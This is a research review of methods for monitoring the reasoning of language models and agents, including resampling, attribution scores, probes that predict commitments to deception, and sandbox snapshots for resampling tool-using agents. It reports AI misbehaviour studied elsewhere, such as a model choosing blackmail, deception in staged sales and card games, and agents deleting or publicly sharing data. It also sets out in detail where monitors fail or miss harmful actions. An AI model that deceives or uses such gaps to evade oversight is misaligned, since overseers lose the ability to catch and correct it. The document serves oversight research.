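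Attention suppression instead highlights sentence 12, which proposes checking for a leading zero. Bogdan and colleagues found a strong link from it to sentence 66, where the model finally explains the discrepancy by saying that leading zeros don't count. The link plausibly shows where that explanation came from. But the chance of a correct answer was still falling at sentence 12, so the method would point an overseer to the wrong sentence if they wanted to know what turned the model toward the correct answer.

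The opposite error is to overrate steps the model would take anyway. Multiplying 6 by 65,536 is one such step, and it scores low under resampling. If someone deleted it and kept the rest of the reasoning, its result would appear in the next sum without any basis, so the multiplication could look crucial.

Results from training fit this pattern. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) describes a method that masks parts of a model's reasoning, measures how far the probability of the answer drops, and gives the important parts more weight in training. Chains of calculation were overrepresented by a factor of 11 among the parts it identified as critical. The weighting improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and reversing it reduced accuracy. The method therefore does measure a kind of importance, but it doesn't identify the places where the reasoning could have gone another way.

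### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting a sentence also produces text the model would not have written. Without sentence 13, "Let's try that approach" refers to nothing. The model's probabilities may then change because the text no longer makes sense, rather than because an idea is missing. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention has the same problem. Off-policy edits had little effect on final decisions in the blackmail study, which is another reason not to assume that deletions and resampled replacements will give similar results.

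Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, try to limit this. They remove sentences from correct mathematical solutions until a small core remains that still leads to the right answer in at least four of five forced completions. They also require the core to be "attainable", meaning that the shortened text must be predictable enough to the model. They score this from 0, when the text is as unpredictable as stating the answer with no reasoning, to 1, when it is as predictable as the full trace, and reject any deletion that takes the score below 0.8.

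Nikankin and colleagues found that deleting a single step often has no measurable effect. Traces are repetitive, and if two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one changes little. A method like AttriCoT, in its default form, would give both sentences a low score even if the answer depends on that fact. Resampling has a similar problem, since the model can write the missing idea again later, but Macar and colleagues could discard the rollouts where that happened.

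Nikankin and colleagues used gradients to decide which sentences to try deleting first. The gradients estimate how much a tiny change to the model's representation of one sentence would alter the probabilities of a later one. The core, meaning the sentences still needed to reach the answer, averaged 18 to 31 percent of the trace's sentences, depending on the model and dataset. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace and ranked the sentences instead, the cores were larger, at 31 to 43 percent. Trying deletions in random order gave cores of 22 to 33 percent, nearly as small as those from gradients, and smaller for one model on one dataset.

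So the result came mostly from checking each deletion, and the low-compute ranking mainly saved time. *ThoughtFold* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses attention to select steps that might be unnecessary and then tests whether removing them harms the answer. An overseer could likewise use low-compute scores to choose a few sentences for resampling, but a sentence like number 13 might never be chosen.

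### How much of the disagreement is noise

Bogdan and colleagues point out that low correlations don't prove that two measures disagree, because resampling scores contain random error. They consider correlations of 0.20 to 0.34 substantial for measures that capture partly different aspects of causation.

The effect of noise on a correlation is easy to estimate. If a share *r* of the variation in the resampling scores is real and the rest is chance, then

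observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √*r*

If half the variation in the effects measured by resampling is chance, the true correlation would be 0.28 rather than 0.20, and 0.48 rather than 0.34 for nearby sentences. For the true correlation to be 0.8, a close match, about 94 percent of the variation would have to be chance. Bogdan and colleagues don't report how much of it is. The share may be large, because the standard error of a sentence's effect on a later one can reach 0.09 with 100 rollouts that keep the sentence and about 50 usable ones without it. Some of the effects they give as examples are hardly bigger than that.

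Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the noise in their own resampling data. They ran 50 rollouts at every step of solutions by small Qwen3 models and looked for consequential steps, which change the chance of reaching the solution's final answer by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model, with its extended reasoning mode turned off, only 1.8 percent of steps on the main test set were consequential. They split the rollouts in half and tested how well one half could find the consequential steps identified by the other. The score was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.02. The results of 25 rollouts therefore only moderately predict the results of another 25.

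This gives a fairer standard than perfect agreement for substitutes that use less compute. Du and colleagues applied it to language models that read the trace and judged how much each step mattered. The best of these judges scored about a ninth as high as the split rollouts, so noise explains little of the failure. In one geometry solution, the model suggests twice, in almost the same words, that it may have made an error. One of these sentences had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

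Nobody seems to have tested AttriCoT in the same way. The test would need only forward passes, because Du and colleagues have published their rollouts, and it would show whether deletion reveals anything about turning points that a reader misses. For now, the best direct evidence is still Bogdan and colleagues' correlations, which cover only 20 traces.

### When the actual trace is what matters

An overseer may still want a local explanation. Suppose an agent is about to run a command that deletes a folder. The overseer may care less about what the agent does in 100 alternative versions of the trace than about what led to this command. AttriCoT also treats parts of the prompt as units, so it could show that the command depends heavily on a line in a web page the agent has just read. That would be a good reason to block the command, whatever the rollouts would have shown.

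*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of words in the prompt with even less compute. It compares the probability of a fixed response under the original prompt with its probability when a marker replaces the words under study. It then uses one backward pass through the network to divide the difference among those words. Each word's score is positive if the word made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely, and the scores add up to the total difference. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many sentences there are. In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, the method did better than six others on 10 of 13 tasks.

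DeltaTrace might help detect hidden hints like the ones Macar and colleagues studied, although it doesn't assign credit to earlier reasoning steps. Adding up log probabilities over the whole trace would combine a hint's many small effects into one number, and the overseer wouldn't need to know which part of the prompt was the hint. Liang and colleagues tested retrieval and reasoning questions, not hidden hints, so this use is speculative. Any part of the prompt that the reasoning merely repeats would also get a high score.

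Local scores have a similar weakness when applied to an agent's reasoning. The sentence that best supports a deletion command is likely to be "I'll delete the folder now", from which the overseer learns nothing new. Nikankin and colleagues had this problem with mathematics, and had to remove every sentence that stated the answer before looking for the important ones. With AttriCoT's matrix, an overseer could trace the influences back from the command to that sentence, and then to whatever supported it. But if the agent had several reasons to delete the folder, the matrix wouldn't show whether the agent would still have deleted it without one of them. The overseer needs to know this before trying to fix the behavior.

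## Predictors trained on resampling data

Rollouts show what the model would have done without a given sentence. Deleting the sentence and rereading the rest takes little compute but doesn't show this. An overseer may not need rollouts for every trace, though. A developer could resample a few thousand traces once, train a small model to predict the results from the prefix, and then run only the small model on live traces.

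The small model is usually a probe, a classifier trained on the network's internal states. The network already computes these states as it generates the trace, so a probe adds almost no computation. If a second copy of the network has to process the trace again to obtain them, the delay is still short. *Drop the Act* (2026) reports that scoring one solution to a programming problem this way takes about 319 milliseconds, and that training a probe takes about two GPU-hours for each subject area. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, processing a 4,208-token trace again would cost about 3 cents, compared with $1,214 for the rollouts.

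The approach comes from work on math problems. Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, labels each step of a solution by whether continuations from that step reach the right answer. A second model learns from these labels and can then score new solutions without generating continuations. In *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026), a small network learns to predict the results of continuations from the model's internal state at the end of an unfinished answer, which helps to choose the most promising of several such answers. *PAIR* (2026) describes two small networks that predict, after 128 to 512 tokens, whether an attempt will succeed and how much compute it will take to finish. A developer can use them during training to decide which attempts to complete.

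A weak predictor is good enough for ranking unfinished answers, because a wrong ranking only wastes some compute. The theoretical guarantee in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* requires only that predictions correlate positively with the true values. An overseer needs much more accurate predictions to decide whether to block an agent.

### Forecasting outcomes and finding forks

A predictor can forecast how a trace will end, or it can detect forking points. Let p(k) be the share of rollouts from the prefix ending at sentence k that end in some outcome, such as a lie. An outcome predictor estimates p(k) itself, while a fork detector estimates whether the change

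Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

is large. A monitor that only has to decide whether to stop an agent needs p(k). Someone who wants to know which step led to the action, or to rewrite that step, needs Δ(k).

A developer can train outcome predictors without resampling. Every finished trace is one rollout from each of its prefixes, so the developer can label all those prefixes with the trace's outcome. A single label is a very noisy estimate of p(k), but the noise averages out over many thousands of traces. But to label forking points, the developer needs many rollouts from just before and just after a sentence.

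Subtracting one forecast from the next doesn't avoid this if the forecasts are accurate mainly because the predictor recognizes the task. Both prefixes belong to the same task, so the subtraction removes the part of the forecast that made it accurate.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, resampled Llama-3.2 3B, a small model, throughout its answers to ten multiple-choice algebra questions. They then trained linear probes directly on these rollouts to predict the outcome distribution at each token. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. At one middle layer, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

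Probes trained on the internal states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read Llama's text also predicted Llama's outcomes. The divergence was 0.19, so Gemma's states gave almost 90 percent of the improvement over the baseline that Llama's own states gave. The remaining advantage of Llama's states may come from information about its likely path that isn't in the text, or Gemma, the smaller model, may just extract less from the text.

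Zur and colleagues held out token positions for testing rather than whole questions, which made the test easier. Outcome distributions change little over long stretches, so a held-out token usually has neighbors in the training data with nearly the same label. The result doesn't show that a probe would work on a question outside the ten in the study.

### Predicting a commitment to deceive

Merrill and Srivastava ran a much larger test, on fork detectors. In the traces they had already searched for turning points, they counted a sentence as a commitment point if it raised the share of deceptive rollouts by more than 0.3. A classifier received information about the trace up to and including a sentence and had to predict whether that sentence was a commitment point.

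For each of four models, they trained classifiers on four of the five situations and tested them on the fifth. A classifier that had only learned the vocabulary of card games would therefore fail on the car sale. They compared three kinds of input:

- **Words:** how often words and word pairs appear in the latest sentence or in the whole prefix, with more weight on rare ones.
- **Activations:** the network's final-layer internal state at the last token of the prefix.
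- **Attention:** how the last token divides its attention between the current sentence and earlier text, how concentrated that attention is, and how sharply both change from one sentence to the next.

The table gives the average AUROC on the situation left out of training. The last three models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained on its output.

| Input | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
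|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, latest sentence | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Words, whole prefix | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Raw activations | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The best classifier for each model scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while predictions from word counts were close to guessing. With training data from only one situation, the best scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.71. A developer would therefore want training data from many kinds of task, which means the initial resampling takes more compute.

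The text may still contain information that word counts miss. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers short excerpts from traces that all ended in deception. The majority predicted deception in 26 percent of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the commitment point, and in 79 percent when it included the sentence at that point. The comparison doesn't include a language model reading the prefix, which would have been a much stronger baseline than word counts. Such a model might still do badly, because the language models that Du and colleagues asked to judge mathematical steps found few of the consequential ones.

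The most helpful attention features measure changes in the model's attention. In one example from the card game, the deception rate jumped at a sentence beginning "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is", and the model's attention shifted toward the text it had just written. A classifier that relies on such shifts may be detecting that the model is reaching a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is deceptive. The best scores for detecting commitments to honesty were similar to those for deception, at 0.68 to 0.73, which fits this explanation. A monitor that mostly detects conclusions would also flag harmless ones.

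The scores could be higher or lower in deployment. The search tested only 14 or 15 sentences per trace, many of them close to the largest jump, so the data included few of the long routine stretches that make up most of a live trace and might be easier to classify. Flagging a sentence that raised the deception rate by 0.28 also counted as an error, although an overseer would probably want to know about it. But commitment points came, on average, 57 to 67 percent of the way through a trace, and no baseline measures how well a classifier could do from position alone.

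### What an AUROC of 0.75 means in live use

The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare commitment points are, but the value of an alarm does. Assume that a classifier's scores are normally distributed, with the same variance for ordinary sentences and for commitment points. Then

AUROC = Φ( d / √2 )

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to d = 0.95. If the overseer accepts false alarms on 20 percent of ordinary sentences, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations above their average. The classifier then catches Φ(0.95 − 0.84), or about 54 percent, of commitment points.

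If one sentence in 1,000 is a commitment point, the classifier raises about 200 false alarms and, on average, 0.54 correct ones per 1,000 sentences, so only about 0.3 percent of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses most of the commitment points. The table includes a much better classifier for comparison.

| False-alarm rate | AUROC 0.75: points caught | AUROC 0.75: alarms correct | AUROC 0.95: points caught | AUROC 0.95: alarms correct |
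|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 0.3% | 93% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 24% | 0.5% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.8% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 22% | 18% |

Real scores may not follow normal distributions. If some commitment points score far above everything else, a strict threshold would work better than the table suggests, and an AUROC alone can't show this.

The assumption that one sentence in 1,000 is a commitment point is also generous. Merrill and Srivastava's averages imply that roughly 0.7 percent of the sentences in deceptive traces are commitment points, but they built the dataset so that half of the traces are deceptive. A deployed agent would reach one in 1,000 only if about 15 percent of its traces were deceptive. If only 1 percent were, the rate would be about one in 15,000, and at a 20 percent false-alarm rate only one alarm in 5,500 would be correct.

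False alarms do less harm if an alarm only triggers rollouts. In the 144-sentence example, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent flags about seven sentences. Running 100 rollouts before each one and 100 after it takes about 1,440 rollouts, an overhead ratio of 720, and would find 24 percent of commitment points. But the same compute is enough for ten rollouts at every sentence, which located 74 percent of the large jumps in Merrill and Srivastava's test on short traces. Samples that small also produce many spurious jumps, so the comparison overstates how well they work, but a classifier with an AUROC of 0.75 still looks like a poor way to place rollouts.

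An alarm could also trigger a mild correction. Merrill and Srivastava suggest rewriting the flagged sentence and letting the model continue. In another experiment, they had Qwen-7B continue from just before a known turning point. For the first 50 tokens, they pushed a small set of its attention heads in a direction associated with honest continuations, and the average deception rate fell from 63 to 52 percent. A monitor with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would go back and apply the same push at a fifth of ordinary sentences, so even small side effects on harmless reasoning would add up.

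### Scores that reflect only the task

Outcome predictors seem to do better than fork detectors. Bulut cites work in which probes predict whether a model will solve a problem, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes from the first four tokens. But researchers usually calculate these scores over problems that vary widely in difficulty, so a probe can score well just by recognizing hard problems, without any information about how a particular attempt is going.

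Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90 of 100 attempts and a hard one in 10 of 100, and a probe gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. The 100 successes and 100 failures form 10,000 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher score in 8,100 pairs, the lower score in 100, and the same score in 1,800. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the probe can't distinguish between attempts at the same problem.

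Bulut splits the pooled score, meaning the AUROC over all problems together, into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, and it is 0.18 in the example. A score that depends only on the problem has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within problems. If a study includes only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled score can't show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt.

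Bulut reconstructed a published result using 128 mathematics problems and 256 public attempts at each, all by a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A probe on the model's internal states at the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, which is near chance, based on the 22 problems with enough of both successes and failures. The within-problem score was also near chance at nine later points, up to token 512.

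Bulut then showed that predicting success doesn't require the trace. In a public collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted whether a given attempt succeeded with an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92 percent of the problems had only one other attempt. The same method reached 0.917 on graduate-level science questions that a different model attempted 256 times each.

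Bulut therefore proposes two controls. Researchers should measure the AUROC within problems when there are many attempts at each, and report how much the probe adds to a question-only baseline when there is only one. Bulut applied the second control to two small models, with a procedure fixed in advance. The baseline combined the problem's rated difficulty, its topic, simple counts from its text and the model's identity, and scored 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the trace raised the score to 0.85. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test detected no benefit but could have missed a moderate one.

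The same problem could affect a probe for deception. It might score well by detecting that an agent is selling a used car on commission, which the operator already knows. Fork detection is less vulnerable because the task stays the same throughout a trace while p(k) changes. This may partly explain why Merrill and Srivastava's scores are lower than those of many outcome probes.

Information about the task is still useful. Bulut accepts that difficulty signals can serve for routing, which means deciding in advance how to handle a problem, such as by sending it to a stronger model. An overseer could similarly use information about the task to choose which rollouts to resample. If 5 percent of tasks carried most of the risk, resampling only those would cut the compute by a factor of about twenty, assuming similar trace lengths. But routing wouldn't help the overseer decide which of two attempts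 at the same risky task to stop.

Some information about individual attempts remained when Bulut removed each problem's average internal state before training the probe, with within-problem AUROC peaking at 0.556 at token 32. Separate probes for each problem did much better on three of the 22 problems, scoring 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. Failures were rare on these three, and on two of them the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. This would be encouraging if it held for agents, since rare failures are what an overseer most wants to catch, but three mathematics problems are very weak evidence.

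Bulut's within-problem result covers only one small model, mathematics problems and the early part of the trace. Bulut leaves open whether larger models or later positions would give different results. The type of probe may also matter.

### Probes that use the whole prefix

Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with close to chance accuracy, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the prefix, worked well. Bulut's within-problem test used a linear probe on the most recent tokens, so a probe that uses the whole prefix might perform better.

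Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on general-knowledge questions, using each trace's final answer as the label. The probes also worked on graduate-level science questions, and further training on 20 of those questions hardly improved them. Their accuracy on the science questions started near chance and rose during the trace. The question doesn't change during the trace, so the probes must have been detecting something the reasoning produced.

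The DeepSeek-R1 probes were also well calibrated, meaning that their confidence closely matched their accuracy. Boppana and colleagues used that confidence to stop the model's reasoning early. On the general-knowledge questions, stopping at 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80 percent confidence saved half of the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

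Sudden changes in such a probe's confidence would be a natural way to detect forks, and tracking them would take almost no compute. Boppana and colleagues didn't compare these changes with rollouts, which they consider too compute-intensive for models of this size. The comparison would be worth making on a smaller model.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues trained attention probes to find the turning point, which they defined as the sentence that most raises the model's confidence when it is forced to answer. In GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They kept only traces in which the reasoning clearly made a difference, which favors sharp turning points.

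The probes rarely found the exact sentence. On mathematics problems like those in the training data, they fired at the turning point in 4 to 27 percent of traces, depending on the model, and before it in 2 to 16 percent. In most of the others they fired later. On three other datasets, they fired at the turning point in 0 to 25 percent of traces. Scalena and colleagues used the probes to cut off unnecessary reasoning, where firing late does no harm, and shortened traces by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. A monitor, however, may fire too late to stop an action. Because the probes learned from forced answers, they also tend to miss the effect of plans.

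Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a statistical guarantee in *Thought calibration*. Their linear probes estimate, for example, whether the answer a model would give now matches the one it would give after its full reasoning. The method uses a separate calibration dataset to set the stopping threshold, so that errors should stay below a chosen limit with high probability. This saved up to 60 percent of reasoning tokens on questions from the same source as the training data, but at most 20 percent on three other datasets.

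An operator would like a similar guarantee that a monitor will miss, say, no more than 5 percent of harmful actions. But the guarantee holds only when new cases resemble the calibration data, and an agent may be most dangerous when it does something new.

### Comparing runs of the same task

The best evidence that a predictor can distinguish attempts at the same task comes from a study of agents. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs of each task from each of three models. The tasks covered customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis. The researchers kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They scored every predictor within each task, as Bulut recommends, so a predictor couldn't improve its score by recognizing hard tasks.

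Their predictor, Precog-RM, uses the text of the agent's actions and the responses it receives. They left out the agent's reasoning because it added no useful information in their tests. A standard text encoder turns each action and response into a list of numbers, and a small network combines these into one point for the whole run. For a new task, the system separately averages the points of a few runs known to have succeeded and a few known to have failed. It then predicts the outcome of another run from the distance between that run's point and each average.

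With about 33 labeled runs of each new task, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the model and task type. With four successes and four failures, it averaged 0.84 to 0.89 for the three models. These scores are for complete runs, but another version makes predictions during a run and abstains when unsure. During training, Gill and colleagues used it to stop runs early if they were unpromising or clearly successful, which cut the compute by up to 47 percent without a clear loss of performance.

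The approach requires labeled runs of the same task. Developers have these during training, when a model attempts each task many times, but a customer usually gives a deployed agent a task only once. Running the task eight more times would have an overhead ratio of only about 8, compared with 7,200 for full resampling. But the predictor needs examples of both outcomes. If the agent does something harmful in 1 percent of runs, collecting four harmful examples takes about 400 runs on average.

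### Retraining for each new model

Most of these predictors use a particular network's internal states, and other networks arrange their states differently. Only one study in the table, by Gill and colleagues, tested a predictor on a model absent from the predictor's training data.

| Study | Source of the labels | Tested on new tasks or questions | Tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zur and colleagues | Rollouts throughout each answer | No | No |
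| Merrill and Srivastava | 50 rollouts at each selected sentence | Yes | No |
| Bulut, public attempts | Success or failure of each attempt | Yes | No |
| Boppana and colleagues | Final answers of finished traces | Yes | No |
| Scalena and colleagues | Forced answers | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Forced answers and another model's judgments | Yes | No |
| Gill and colleagues | Success or failure of whole runs | Yes, with labeled runs of the same task | Yes |

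Precog-RM takes text as input, so it can be used on models it wasn't trained on. When Gill and colleagues trained it on one model's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC was 0.795. When the training data included runs from two other models, the average was 0.835. These results suggest that a developer could start monitoring a new model with a predictor trained on older ones, at least where actions and responses contain enough information for the predictor to use.

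A probe for a new model needs new training data. Merrill and Srivastava generated 91.5 billion tokens for four models, or about 23 billion per model. That many tokens would cover full analyses of about 760 traces like those of Bogdan and colleagues, and would cost about $900,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's standard output price. A developer that monitors millions of traces could easily justify the expense, but it would have to pay again for each new model, and perhaps after further training of the same one. In *PAIR*, the model keeps changing during training, so the predictors rely on a rolling window of the latest 2,048 labels.

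Some developers already run probes in their products, so the engineering is feasible. Finding enough examples of rare harm to train on is harder. Merrill and Srivastava avoided this problem by staging situations that rewarded lying. Nobody has shown that their classifiers would work on an agent that misleads its employer in ordinary work, and enough real cases to test this would be hard to find.

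## Resampling an agent that uses tools

A model can solve a mathematics problem by generating text alone, so its rollouts need only the model. An agent waits for a result after each action, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test, and its next reasoning depends on that result. Any rollout that goes past the next action therefore needs something to supply those results.

A researcher can end each rollout at the agent's next action without executing it, have a language model simulate the tool results, or give each rollout its own copy of the environment.

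### Stopping at the next action

In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues ended each rollout at the model's next action, the emails it decided to send, so they didn't have to work out how Kyle Johnson would reply.

Stopping each sample at the next action keeps the compute low. If a monitor draws R samples of every action, each starting from the beginning of the reasoning that leads to it, the model writes each part of the trace about R more times, so the overhead ratio is about R however long the agent works. With full continuations, which run to the end of the task, the ratio is again about R × N/2, where N is now the number of actions.

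Resampling shows how likely an agent is to take an action, but not what the action leads to. For example, an agent might copy a customer database to another folder, which looks like a routine backup, and then share that folder publicly three steps later.

Agreement between samples isn't reassuring either, because an agent that has misunderstood its task tends to repeat the mistake. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected repeated failures by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. When they restarted these runs at the first irreversible action, the agents recovered without help in an average of only 3.5 percent of attempts. A monitor that sampled such an agent's next refund 20 times might well get the same wrong amount every time.

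Whoever resamples an agent also has to decide which actions count as the same. Two differently worded commands can delete the same folder. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, the tool calls for refunds of €2.66 and €12.26 on the same order differed only in the amount.

### Inventing the tool results

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs to failed agent runs. For each step, a model proposed three small corrections, and the system checked whether any of them would have turned the failure into a success. It ran the corrected program for programming tasks, but relied on a model to predict the outcome for school mathematics, web search and medical browsing.

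CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 percent, but 354 of those repairs were only predicted to work, not confirmed by execution. On the programming tasks, where repairs were tested by execution, it repaired 41.2 percent of failures, while asking the model to refine its own answer repaired 80.3 percent. On the other three benchmarks, CausalFlow repaired far more failures than this simpler method. Part of that lead may come from predictions that overstated CausalFlow's success, since the simpler method had to produce a correct final answer.

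Simulating a whole environment is harder than predicting success or failure. The simulator has to make up the contents of files that the agent hasn't opened yet. If it fills a folder with only temporary files in every rollout, deleting the folder will always look harmless.

Replaying recorded tool results avoids having to invent them, but it works only until the agent runs a new command, which has no recorded result. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a similar approach for conversations, in which one of the model's earlier replies is changed and the user's later messages are replayed from the record. A real user might have answered the changed reply differently.

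### Copying the sandbox

Coding agents usually run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that an operator can save and restore. The saved copy, or snapshot, has to capture the files and the memory of running programs at the same moment. Otherwise a restored program may try to use files that no longer exist.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In their software repair tasks, the average step changed 12.2 percent of the process memory and about 0.005 percent of the files. They compared it with E2B and CubeSandbox, two existing systems that save whole virtual machines, and with copying the files and rerunning all the earlier commands.

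| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| E2B | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Copying files and rerunning commands | 0.31 seconds | 14.2 seconds |

DeltaBox saves snapshots while the agent waits for the language model, so the agent loses no time. It can also start up to 64 copies from one snapshot, taking at most about 5 milliseconds each. Saving a snapshot at each of 50 steps with E2B would pause the agent for about 54 seconds in total. Even so, all the snapshot systems restore in under a second, while a continuation can take minutes, so copying the sandbox is no longer the slow part.

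A copy can still be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference came from the environment. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 of the 24 when it was 20 percent. The snapshots matched the original state exactly in everything they recorded, but they left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position as well eliminated the differences.

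They also found that the faulty copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. They want researchers to measure how often restored runs match the live run, and found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed.

The mismatch matters less for resampling than it might seem, because an overseer wants to know the range of what could happen, and a tool failure at a different moment is part of that range. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the final grade never changed. The agreement between copies is more of a concern, because if every copy meets the same tool failure, 20 continuations aren't 20 independent samples of what the environment might do.

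### Twenty samples or twenty continuations

Suppose a coding agent makes 50 tool calls, and call 26 would delete a folder. The token counts and speeds are assumptions. The instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens. At each step, the agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning and commands at 50 to 100 tokens a second, and the tool takes 5 seconds to return 1,500 tokens. By call 26, the agent's context has grown to 60,000 tokens.

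The table compares the cost of 20 samples of the agent's action at call 26 with that of 20 full continuations from the same point, at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices. It excludes the cost of sandboxes and of storing cached text.

| | 20 samples of the next action | 20 full continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls to run | 0 | 500 |
| Tokens written by the agent | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| New tool output to read | 0 | 750,000 |
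| Cached context to read | 1.2 million | 41 million |
| Cost | $0.64 | $24 |
| Overhead ratio | 0.4 | 10 |
| Waiting time, run in parallel | 5 to 10 seconds | 4 to 6 minutes |

About a third of the $24 goes to rereading, because every call in a continuation first loads the whole context so far, which averages 84,000 tokens. Without caching, the continuations would cost about $346.

Having a model invent the tool results wouldn't necessarily save money. The simulator would have to write 750,000 tokens, which adds $30 at the same price per token, and each result would take 15 to 30 seconds instead of the 5 seconds a real tool takes. A cheaper model could simulate the tools, because only the agent has to be the monitored model. Simulation mainly saves the work of making the environment copyable.

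If 12 of the 20 samples delete the folder, the overseer learns that the command wasn't a fluke. But some of the other eight might delete it later, at call 30, and the overseer would only see that by continuing those runs. Twenty samples is also a small number for either method. If none of the 20 rollouts ends in harm, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

Sampling the next action could work as blocking monitoring, because a wait of 5 to 10 seconds before one risky command is tolerable in a run that takes 8 to 12 minutes. Sampling continuations is much harder to justify while an agent waits, because one typically takes four to six minutes and the slowest of 20 would take longer. It suits delayed monitoring better, or an action so serious that a person would have to approve it anyway.

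A monitor that reads the agent's run can also be slow. Canale and Soulis also had supervisor models watch each run and decide, before every irreversible action, whether to replace it. Runs had 17 such actions on average. The five supervisors wrote between 1,008 and 8,660 tokens per check, depending on the model, which would take from 10 seconds to almost 3 minutes at the speeds assumed above. Twenty short samples of the next action therefore take about as many tokens as one check by the supervisor that wrote the most, but less time because they run in parallel.

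The evidence for the supervisors is stronger, though. Their interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points on runs that were heading for failure. Canale and Soulis didn't test whether resampling the next action could do the same.

### Messages, payments and other people's servers

Restoring a sandbox doesn't undo anything outside it. If 20 continuations each pay an invoice, the supplier receives 20 payments. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can repeat a harmless request, such as downloading a software package, but that undoing a change to a remote database needs cooperation from outside the sandbox. The remote service might support transactions that it can cancel, the operator might hold back outgoing messages until one branch is chosen, or a later action might compensate for an earlier one.

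For most outside effects, the practical solution is to disconnect the rollouts from real mail servers and payment systems and return a fake confirmation. A "message sent" notice is easy to fake, but the agent's next step may depend on the recipient's reply, which is hard to fake. So even a perfectly copied sandbox reintroduces simulation errors when the agent deals with other people, which is often where it can do the most damage.

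Research on replay has mostly avoided this difficulty. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations in its demonstrations. In Canale and Soulis's back office, the agent can't undo refunds or emails, but the researchers can reset the whole shop because it is a data structure. A company could do something similar with a test copy of its own order database, but not with its bank.

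### Finding the step that caused a failure

After an agent fails, the operator wants to know which step to fix. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. Checking whether a step is decisive requires rerunning the agent, but researchers usually ask a language model to read the log instead. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an early study of this task, models had trouble identifying the exact step in a long history. Shah reports that the best accuracy on that study's benchmark is about 14 percent.

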